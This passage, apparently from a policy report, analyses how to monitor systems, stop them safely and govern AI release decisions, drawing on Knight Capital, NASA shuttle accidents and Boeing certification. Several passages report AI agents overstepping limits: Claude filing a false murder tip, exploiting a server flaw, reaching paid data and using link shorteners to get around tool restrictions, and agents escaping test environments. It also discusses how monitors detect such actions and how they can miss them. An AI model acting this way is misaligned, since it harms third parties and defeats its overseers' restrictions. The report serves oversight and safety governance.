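| Original monitor and a second check | 94 | 1,000 | 6 | 5 |

The second check works this well only if it can recognise the harmless events that the monitor flagged. If both look for the same suspicious words, for example, the second check will make many of the same mistakes.

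Counting alarms would not reveal a serious change either. If harmful events doubled to 200 a day, the original monitor would raise 99 more alarms, but with 100,000 false alarms a day, the total would vary by several hundred by chance.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of the company's records for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic first screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that remained, or about 2%. People spending two minutes on each of these would have needed about 150 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

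Finding all four again is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how many the search might have missed. A search that overlooked half of all such incidents would still have had a one in 16 chance of finding all four. The four incidents were probably also similar to one another, since the same partner built the evaluations they came from.

A team can estimate how often a monitor misses events by planting harmless copies of the events it should catch. If the monitor catches all of 300 independent planted cases, the rule of three puts its miss rate for cases of that kind below 1% with 95% confidence. This test cannot show whether the monitor would catch kinds of harm the team has not imagined.

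The action should also depend on how reliable the alarm is. If only one alarm in 1,000 is real, the service can hold each flagged request for a few seconds while a second system checks it, but it cannot shut down for every alarm. A confirmed fault that is still spreading needs a much stronger response.

### Stopping safely

Before release, the builders have to decide what a safe state is. Hansson's self-shutdown principle is easiest to apply to a train, which is usually safe when it stands still. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe, so it needs a way to reach the hard shoulder. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. At Fukushima the running reactors shut down after the earthquake as designed, but the tsunami then cut off the power for cooling them. If software stops suddenly while moving customers' records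 between databases, it may leave half of the records in each. A safer state might be one in which people can read the records but not change them.

Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, had none of this ready on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated the failure and fined the firm $12 million in 2013. Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician had failed to copy it to the eighth, and no one else had checked. The new code reused a software flag that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003. On the eighth server, the flag still activated the old function.

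The old function kept sending orders because a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that signalled when a customer's order was complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the fault continued.

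Before the market opened that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error and named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, nobody had to act on them, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Staff made things worse when they tried to reverse the change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so those servers started to run the old function too. A rehearsal with realistic orders would probably have exposed this, because the old version was safe only with the old kind of order.

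An automatic stop would have been much faster than any of the staff. Knight's account for such positions had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could halt trading. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $150 million a minute, so a stop at that limit would probably have acted within seconds.

The mechanism for stopping a system should not depend on the part that may fail. If the stop command has to pass through an overloaded server, it may arrive too late or not at all. Facebook had a similar problem in October 2021, when a faulty maintenance command disconnected its data centres and disabled many of the internal tools its engineers would have used to repair the fault. A trading firm can enforce its position limit in a separate program that cuts the connection to the market when the limit is exceeded. It can test that program regularly on the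 live system at a quiet time.

Somebody on duty also needs permission to use the stop without waiting for a manager. Knight had no adequate written procedure for responding to such an incident, and its staff tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. If an unnecessary stop would cost a firm $50,000 and a real fault costs $10 million a minute, waiting one more minute is more expensive on average whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds one in 200. People who wait until they are sure will wait far too long, especially if they expect blame for a mistaken stop. A sensible rule is to let one person stop the system but require two to restart it.

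### Monitoring AI models after release

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the developers who sign it to monitoring their models after release. They must gather information on what the models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have, and use it to check whether the risk is still acceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and analysis of usage records that protects privacy. Developers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to study their models. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the responses include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

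The code lets developers choose their own indicators and trigger levels, but it sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that seldom looks for incidents may meet every deadline and still report months after the harm.

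Anthropic took 81 days to report one minor incident in 2026. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October.

The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes its instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

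The police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The spam filter was a useful barrier, but it was not Anthropic's, and the company had no reason to count on it. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable.

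The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching webpages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency involved and said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. These cases were much less serious than the break-in by OpenAI's agents in the same month as the tip. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI firms to secure their systems.

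Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, and said it was changing its training to make this less likely. That explanation does not fit the police tip well, because no rule barred the model from submitting forms. The instructions listed the harmful actions their writers could think of. A monitor that counted every form sent to an outside website would have detected the tip even if nobody had anticipated a false murder report.

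Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company had also stopped the activity that caused the trouble by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a reasonable safe state, since the company can still test its models on copies of websites. Access is to stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

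Anthropic gave no figure for "reliably". It could let outsiders check the condition by publishing how many planted cases the monitor must catch and how quickly. The time limit matters as much as the number, because a monitor that caught every false tip but took 81 days to do so would still be too slow.

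## Deciding who can block a release

Anthropic itself will judge when its monitoring is reliable enough to restore web access for its tests. Safety margins, staged releases and trigger levels also require somebody to compare evidence with a condition and then allow or refuse the next step. The condition is only advisory if nobody can refuse, or if the person who can refuse also has to meet the launch date.

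### What makes a practice a requirement

It would be hard to prove that anyone had broken a rule like "test every new model thoroughly before release". Under a stricter rule, a company cannot give a new model to any customer until the head of safety has signed the test report. She must receive the report five working days before the launch, or the company must postpone the launch.

The stricter rule applies to a named decision, so the company has to choose that decision carefully. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, so a rule about public launches would have applied too late. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an earlier check for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, in which an evaluation of the model's behaviour can block its use inside the company.

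The deadline matters because refusing is hardest on launch day, when everything else is ready. It also gives the head of safety time to question the report. She needs staff who understand the system and a boss who isn't running the launch. If her bonus depends on the launch date, she isn't independent of the schedule, even if she reports to someone else.

The last element is a penalty for skipping the required signature. If a company weighs only money, a fine deters it when the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from skipping. If an early launch is worth $10 million and the chance of being caught is one in ten, the fine has to exceed $100 million. Inside a company, a technical lock can work better than a punishment, because nobody can skip the signature unnoticed if the release software won't run without it.

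### Two burdens of proof

Evidence about a new system is often inconclusive, and whether it is released then depends on who has the burden of proof. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but can usually start selling a dietary supplement without approval. To ban a supplement, the FDA has to show that it is unsafe. The agency proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant, in 1997 but banned it only in 2004, after reports had linked it to more than 100 deaths.

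An invented example shows what each burden costs. Suppose that 100 systems come up for release and ten of them are dangerous.

| Test result | Safe systems | Dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly good | 50 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 39 | 5 |
| Clearly bad | 1 | 4 |

If builders must show that each system is safe, they release 51 systems, one of them dangerous. If objectors must show that a system is unsafe, builders release 95, six of them dangerous. The first rule blocks five more dangerous systems but also 39 more safe ones, so it is better if releasing a dangerous system does more than about eight times as much harm as holding back a safe one. With better tests, fewer results are inconclusive, so the first rule holds back fewer safe systems.

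The burden of proof can also shift informally. On the night before the *Challenger* launch in 1986, engineers who worried that cold would affect the seals had to prove that launching was dangerous.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the burden of proof depends on whether the company's advisers decide that a model has a dangerous ability. If the model's automated test scores stay below preset levels, the advisers may conclude that it lacks the ability and recommend nothing further. Once they decide that it has reached the "High" threshold, they must be confident that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk before they recommend release. A model may therefore avoid the stricter burden if the tests miss an ability. OpenAI can still choose to be cautious when judging a model's abilities, as it did with ChatGPT agent.

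The rule that led Anthropic to protect Claude Opus 4 as a precaution placed the burden of proof on the company. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but says it cannot commit to doing so unilaterally. In some circumstances, it does promise to delay development until it has such an argument. One is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

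### Who holds the power to refuse

Before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, the managers who ran the Space Shuttle's schedule could also waive its technical requirements. The accident investigation board told NASA to give all power over waivers to an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule.

NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. When a decision leaves some risk to people, the relevant authority must agree that the technical case is sound, and the safety organisation must agree that the risk is acceptable. The people exposed to the risk must consent to it, and the programme manager must formally accept it. Astronauts can give consent, but builders of most other systems cannot ask everyone who might be hurt.

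A dispute can go up to NASA's Administrator, who is also responsible for the schedule. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both declined to approve the launch of the shuttle *Discovery*, because foam might come off parts of its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and the two officials accepted this and did not appeal. *Discovery* returned safely, but that is weak evidence about who was right, since neither side thought a disaster likely. The technical authority had put the objection on record and forced the Administrator to answer it, but it could not stop the launch.

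A regulator can also refuse the head of the organisation. Britain gave its offshore regulator this power after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found the government's earlier inspections superficial. The government moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

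Under regulations first made in 1992, the operator of an offshore installation must write a safety case that identifies the major hazards and shows that the risks have been reduced as far as reasonably practicable. The installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted the safety case, and breaking this rule is a crime. The operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years and have independent specialists check safety-critical equipment. Because the regulator accepts the operator's argument instead of prescribing a design, the operator remains responsible for safety.

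Equipment can still be poorly maintained after the regulator has accepted a company's safety document. When the HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007, it found that some companies maintained safety-critical equipment much better than others. Acceptance also depends on having enough inspectors who can recognise a bad argument, and any new technology has few of them.

In US aircraft certification, the FAA lets a manufacturer set up a unit of its own employees who examine designs and test results and can approve many of them on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the agency could hardly hire enough specialists to replace them. But the manufacturer pays their salaries and influences their careers. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve individual members of these units and prohibited managers from interfering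 with their work. The FAA still has to decide which questions to keep for itself, and it learns about a new design largely from the manufacturer.

An outside auditor may have a financial reason to please the company, even without a boss there. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded a limit on airborne particles, but independent checks found that 59% did.

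The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The result shows that outside auditors can be unreliable when the company they inspect chooses and pays them. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers made several at once. Even when an auditor reports honestly, somebody else has to act on the report.

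### How a release decision passes through three AI companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published frameworks of twelve developers. The table covers the three companies with the strongest public models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025, under revision in August 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
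| Who recommends | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers, using a written safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The Launch Review forum |
| Who can override or must also approve | The board and an independent trust, in one situation | The board, which may reverse a decision | A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors complements the launch reviews |
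| Who outside sees the evidence | External reviewers in some cases | Testers and four groups of assessors | External safety testers |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out the policy and approves relevant release decisions. The officer and the chief executive approve each Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. This extra approval is sensible because every competing company can make that argument.

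Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report if the trust asks for it. It also requires review if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The trust must approve the reviewers.

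Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive 37 days after the board receives it. Executives have already approved the report by the time it reaches the board, which means outside review can lead to a decision being corrected but cannot prevent it. Anthropic wants the outside review to finish before the board's review and may require this later.

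The policy also gives employees some power. At least 200 of them receive the complete report, and staff can report breaches anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but it doesn't judge whether the decisions were right. Anthropic says the August report also contains Claude's review of one risk assessment. A model may well find mistakes in an argument, but Claude is not an independent reviewer of the danger it poses.

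OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The leaders can also decide without the group, since it has no power to "filibuster". Under OpenAI's framework, the group is expected to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so its judgement about safety also has to take the schedule into account.

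The board has more power. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes a board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that receives briefings on major releases and can delay them. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the committee can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. On paper, this is probably the strongest veto at any of the three companies. Its value depends on what the committee learns before a launch, and company leaders provide the briefings.

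The advisers also need people to test the models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

The 2025 framework sets a higher "Critical" threshold, at which a model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. By August 2026 the company thought that Astra might have reached it, and was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had paused some training for two weeks and still had on hold its largest planned training run of one kind. On 3 September it released Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

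Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *AI responsibility update* (2026). ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that an internal body must approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly. Outsiders also test the models, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on their work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes other changes in the framework's April version but calls its new governance section thin and too reliant on internal judgement.

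### What the law adds

Companies can change their own frameworks. Governments have added legal duties and several voluntary promises.

| Rule | What is binding | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
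| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations |
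| US government access before release | Nothing on paper. Companies may give the government up to 30 days' early access. | Federal agencies | None in the framework, but the government has used export controls |
| White House Accord | Nothing in law. Six companies agreed to create safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. | Auditors the companies hire | None in the accord |

None of these rules formally requires a developer to get permission before a release. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a report justifying the risk but doesn't have to wait for an answer, so it is then mainly up to the regulator to show that something is wrong.

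It is also unclear how far the Act covers work inside companies. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after their agents escaped test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could not act against an experiment that damages someone else's computers, though it could act against a model on the market.

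The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models used very large amounts of computing. The law gives these developers' frameworks some legal force by making their own promises enforceable. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have gone further and prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban when it brought the law closer to California's.

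California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with sales of $50 billion a year takes in about every ten minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of sales. A public lawsuit could also drive away customers, but a regulator cannot count on that.

The American access arrangement is voluntary, and the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and requested the restricted preview of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer may therefore face a veto without knowing what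 evidence would satisfy the officials who hold it, and outsiders cannot tell whether those officials treat competitors alike.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the accord gives Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX until the end of December to hire auditors, but minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Auditors may therefore have no common standard to check companies against for the first month. The accord is voluntary, although a company that misled the public about its audits could face action under ordinary consumer protection law.

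### Proposals for AI auditing

OpenAI has begun to let outside specialists work on its premises, starting with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 16 November). They assess how its models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The protocols cover conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors inside the company can examine problems that a tester with access only to the finished product would miss.

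The experiment in Gujarat suggests further protections. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Anthropic already excludes reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. That rule is useful but hard to satisfy while few people outside the industry know how to examine an advanced model.

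*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Stating the level, rather than just calling a system "audited", would let the public know how thorough the audit was. None of the levels lets an auditor stop a release. A company could give an auditor's objection more weight by blocking the release until a named executive overrules the objection in writing, as Griffin had to do openly in 2006.

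### Whether rules should bind when knowledge changes quickly

Anthropic's policy is good evidence against fixing technical details in law. The 2023 version required tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in effective computing power. A year later Anthropic reported that one set of tests had been three days late, and that it could not make confident predictions about the buffer with its methods. It also found that the short interval had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. If a legislature had written the original numbers into law, developers might have spent years meeting requirements that Anthropic no longer believed in.

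But a company that can change its own rules can also drop a good one when it becomes expensive, and competition makes that more tempting. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its strictest standards alone because it fears that less careful developers would set the pace of AI development if it paused. A rule that applied to every competitor would remove much of that concern, at least in the countries that enforced it. Anthropic's policy suggests that outside bodies should judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

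Lawmakers can make the procedure binding and leave the technical content easier to change. Britain's offshore regulations, for example, require an operator to have an accepted safety case but let it use new equipment and new methods of analysis to make the case. For AI, a law could state who must approve a release, when the evidence is due and what happens if the developer skips the step. A regulator could update the required tests every few months. This seems better than using a fixed list of tests or relying entirely on company policies, provided that the regulator can hire people who understand the models.

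If a law only makes companies keep their own promises, a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less. For example, "we will apply appropriate safeguards" is harder to enforce than "we will stop if more than 1% of attacks succeed." The law therefore has to require specific commitments, such as a threshold and what the developer will do if a model crosses it.

National rules could also replace stronger local ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing no bill. Congress could avoid this by setting a minimum standard and letting states demand more, but developers would then have to follow several sets of rules.

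## Whether aviation, spaceflight, medicine and defence follow their own rules

A law that requires a safety case, a test or a signature can fail because organisations ignore it, or because obeying it does not reduce harm. Each kind of failure needs its own evidence. The doctors who gave the experimental drug TGN1412 to volunteers followed their protocol, and six men still ended up in intensive care. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature births, on condition that its maker ran another trial. The company met the condition and reported in 2019 that the drug had not worked, but this did not protect patients for another four years, because Makena stayed on the market until 2023.

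### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the detailed evidence comes from accident inquiries. Investigators can demand documents and testimony, so they often learn how people came to bend a rule. But they study only organisations that had accidents. Suppose 90 of 100 similar companies regularly waive their own safety limits, and waivers make no difference to safety. Investigators will still find waivers at about nine in ten of the companies they study. To learn whether waivers cause accidents, they would have to look just as closely at companies that had no accidents.

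The same problem affects general theories of accidents. Perrow thought that accidents were inevitable in some complex systems, while other researchers pointed to organisations that had run dangerous systems safely for years. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues complain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the two sides had no systematic way to settle the argument. Aviation, for example, seems to support Perrow when a plane crashes and his critics when the crash rate falls.

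Surveys can include organisations that have had no accident, but they depend on who replies and what those people are willing to say. Auditors see the documents directly but often see little else. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London that audits tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened in practice, and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was any good. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave quotes him in a speech on safety cases (Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

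Experiments give the best evidence of whether a rule reduces harm, but disasters are too rare for an experiment to measure. Researchers therefore measure more common harms, such as workplace injuries or complications after surgery.

### Challenger and Columbia

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up just after launch in January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, because insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Each accident killed seven astronauts. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance to explain *Challenger*, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) applied it to both accidents.

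| | Booster seals (*Challenger*) | Tank foam (*Columbia*) |
|---|---|---|
| What the design required | Hot gas never touches the rubber sealing rings | No debris comes off the tank |
| First departure | Second flight, 1981: gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring | First flight, 1981: large amounts of debris |
| Reason for flying on | A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory | Crews already expected to replace damaged tiles after each flight |
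| Late warning | January 1985: after three very cold nights, gas passed one ring and reached the next | October 2002: a large piece of foam hit part of a booster |
| Response | Engineers thought such cold unlikely to recur | Managers put off the deadline for a fix until after *Columbia*'s flight |

In both cases, NASA first treated the damage as a violation of the design, then as something the design could tolerate, and finally as normal. Each safe landing seemed to confirm the decision. Foam came off the tank's left bipod ramp on about 10% of the flights for which there was evidence. At that rate, there is a 59% chance that five flights in a row will lose no foam from the ramp, so a run like that was very weak evidence that the problem had gone away.

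This kind of drift can happen even amid extensive formal procedure, as the history of the seals shows. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. NASA engineer Leon Ray called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to the second memo. In December 1982 NASA stopped counting the second ring in each joint as a reliable backup. Its rules required a backup, so it granted itself a waiver in March 1983. Many managers still believed the second ring would almost always work. Leveson and colleagues think this false confidence contributed to the decision to launch *Challenger* in the cold.

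The laboratory result in the table also showed a smaller safety margin than it seemed to. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, but the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which gives a safety factor of about 1.06.

A safety check probably made the damage more common. Before launch, technicians forced air into the joint to test the seals for leaks. By early 1984, NASA had quadrupled the test pressure, and engineers came to suspect that the air was blowing holes in the protective putty that let hot gas through. The Commission's table lists heat or gas damage at the seals on 2 of the first 8 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, and on 12 of the next 15.

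In July 1985, after a second O-ring had also burned, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until the problem was resolved. The booster manager waived it before every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last. NASA had the kind of stopping rule safety engineers recommend, but the person responsible for the boosters could waive it.

On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold could stop the O-rings from sealing. They had no test data to prove it, but the flight record would have helped their case. The type of joint that later failed had been damaged on all four earlier flights with joints below 65°F (18°C), compared with 3 of 19 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, the chance of such a pattern would be about one in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 65°F cutoff was chosen afterwards. But *Challenger*'s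 joints were at about 31°F, far colder than on any earlier flight, so even a weak pattern was a reason to wait. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion.

*Columbia*'s engineers had an even harder task, because managers wanted proof that the foam strike was dangerous. The engineers needed photographs of the wing to provide it, but their request for outside help was not passed on. They used a program called Crater, which predicted serious damage. Crater had been designed for much smaller impacts, and the engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. The team decided that it overestimated the damage. By the time the analysis reached senior managers, it no longer included most of the team's doubts.

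Another explanation of these accidents emphasises deliberate choices made under pressure. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, recounts the Presidential Commission's conclusion that managers there and at Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. The managers rejected the engineers' calls for a delay. NASA signed the 1983 waiver less than a week before a launch. Two managers said in interviews that it did so to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. Before *Columbia*'s last flight, delays had used up all the slack in the schedule for launching part of the space station by a fixed date.

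Vaughan wrote most of the relevant chapter of the Board's report on *Columbia*, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the report is weaker support for her explanation than an independent finding would be. Rae and Alexander also considered whether managers had knowingly accepted the danger from foam, and found no direct evidence that they had. But their method assumes that people acted reasonably on what they believed, so it could hardly have shown that managers knowingly accepted the danger.

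Normalisation explains the years of small decisions better, since many of the people who made them clearly thought the Shuttle was safe. It explains the night before *Challenger*'s launch less well, because the engineers stated the danger and managers overruled them. The two readings suggest different remedies, and NASA needed both. If people have stopped noticing a danger, somebody needs to examine the whole trend and compare it with the original design. When people know about the danger but are in a hurry, somebody who isn't responsible for the schedule needs the power to refuse.

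### Boeing and delegated certification

On the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software called MCAS could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to such a fault in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's delegated certification staff knew of the test, and none told the FAA.

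The committee also published the results of Boeing's November 2016 survey of 523 employees who did this delegated work. In it, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences if they reported it. This does not mean that 39% had approved something they thought unsafe. The results still matter, because delegation works only if these employees are willing to tell the FAA things their managers would prefer to leave out. Hindsight cannot explain the answers, since the survey took place almost two years before the first crash.

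In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon. Downer, who attributes the reliability of airliners largely to decades of learning from failures, wrote soon afterwards that the cause of this one looked strangely ordinary. When a manufacturer is to blame for a mechanical failure, he argued, the cause is usually something its tests and models missed, but here somebody seemed to have left out the panel's bolts. He saw this as a sign that Boeing's culture had declined, but warned against drawing large conclusions from small samples.

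The NTSB confirmed in 2025 that the four bolts were missing. Workers had opened the panel at the factory so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's rules required a record whenever workers removed such parts, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody made a record. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA had failed to deal with repeated breaches of the same procedure. Boeing had failed to follow a good rule, whereas the 787 battery had passed a certification process that overlooked the danger.

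One failed procedure is little evidence of how often Boeing broke its rules. After the blowout, the FAA conducted 89 audits of 737 production, and the *New York Times* reported that Boeing failed 33 of them, or 37%. The failures covered a wide range of faults, many far less serious than a missing bolt.

Boeing has changed how it manages its delegated staff, but the pressure on them has not disappeared. In February 2024 an FAA-appointed expert panel found that a reorganisation had made it harder for managers to interfere, though they could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the blowout. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the member had judged that it did not meet the standards.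 The member had refused at first, which is how the arrangement should work, and the FAA learned of the pressure.

That same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that each new aircraft needs before delivery. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue them in alternate weeks. If the FAA published the number of faults each group found, the figures would provide a simple test of whether Boeing's inspectors were as strict as the FAA's.

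### Studies that drug companies owe after approval

The FDA often approves a drug while questions remain, and requires the company to answer them in later studies. Each study has a schedule, so outsiders can check whether companies finish them. In 2017, Steven Woloshin and colleagues checked 614 studies from 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of them. Another 25% were delayed or still running, and 20% had not started.

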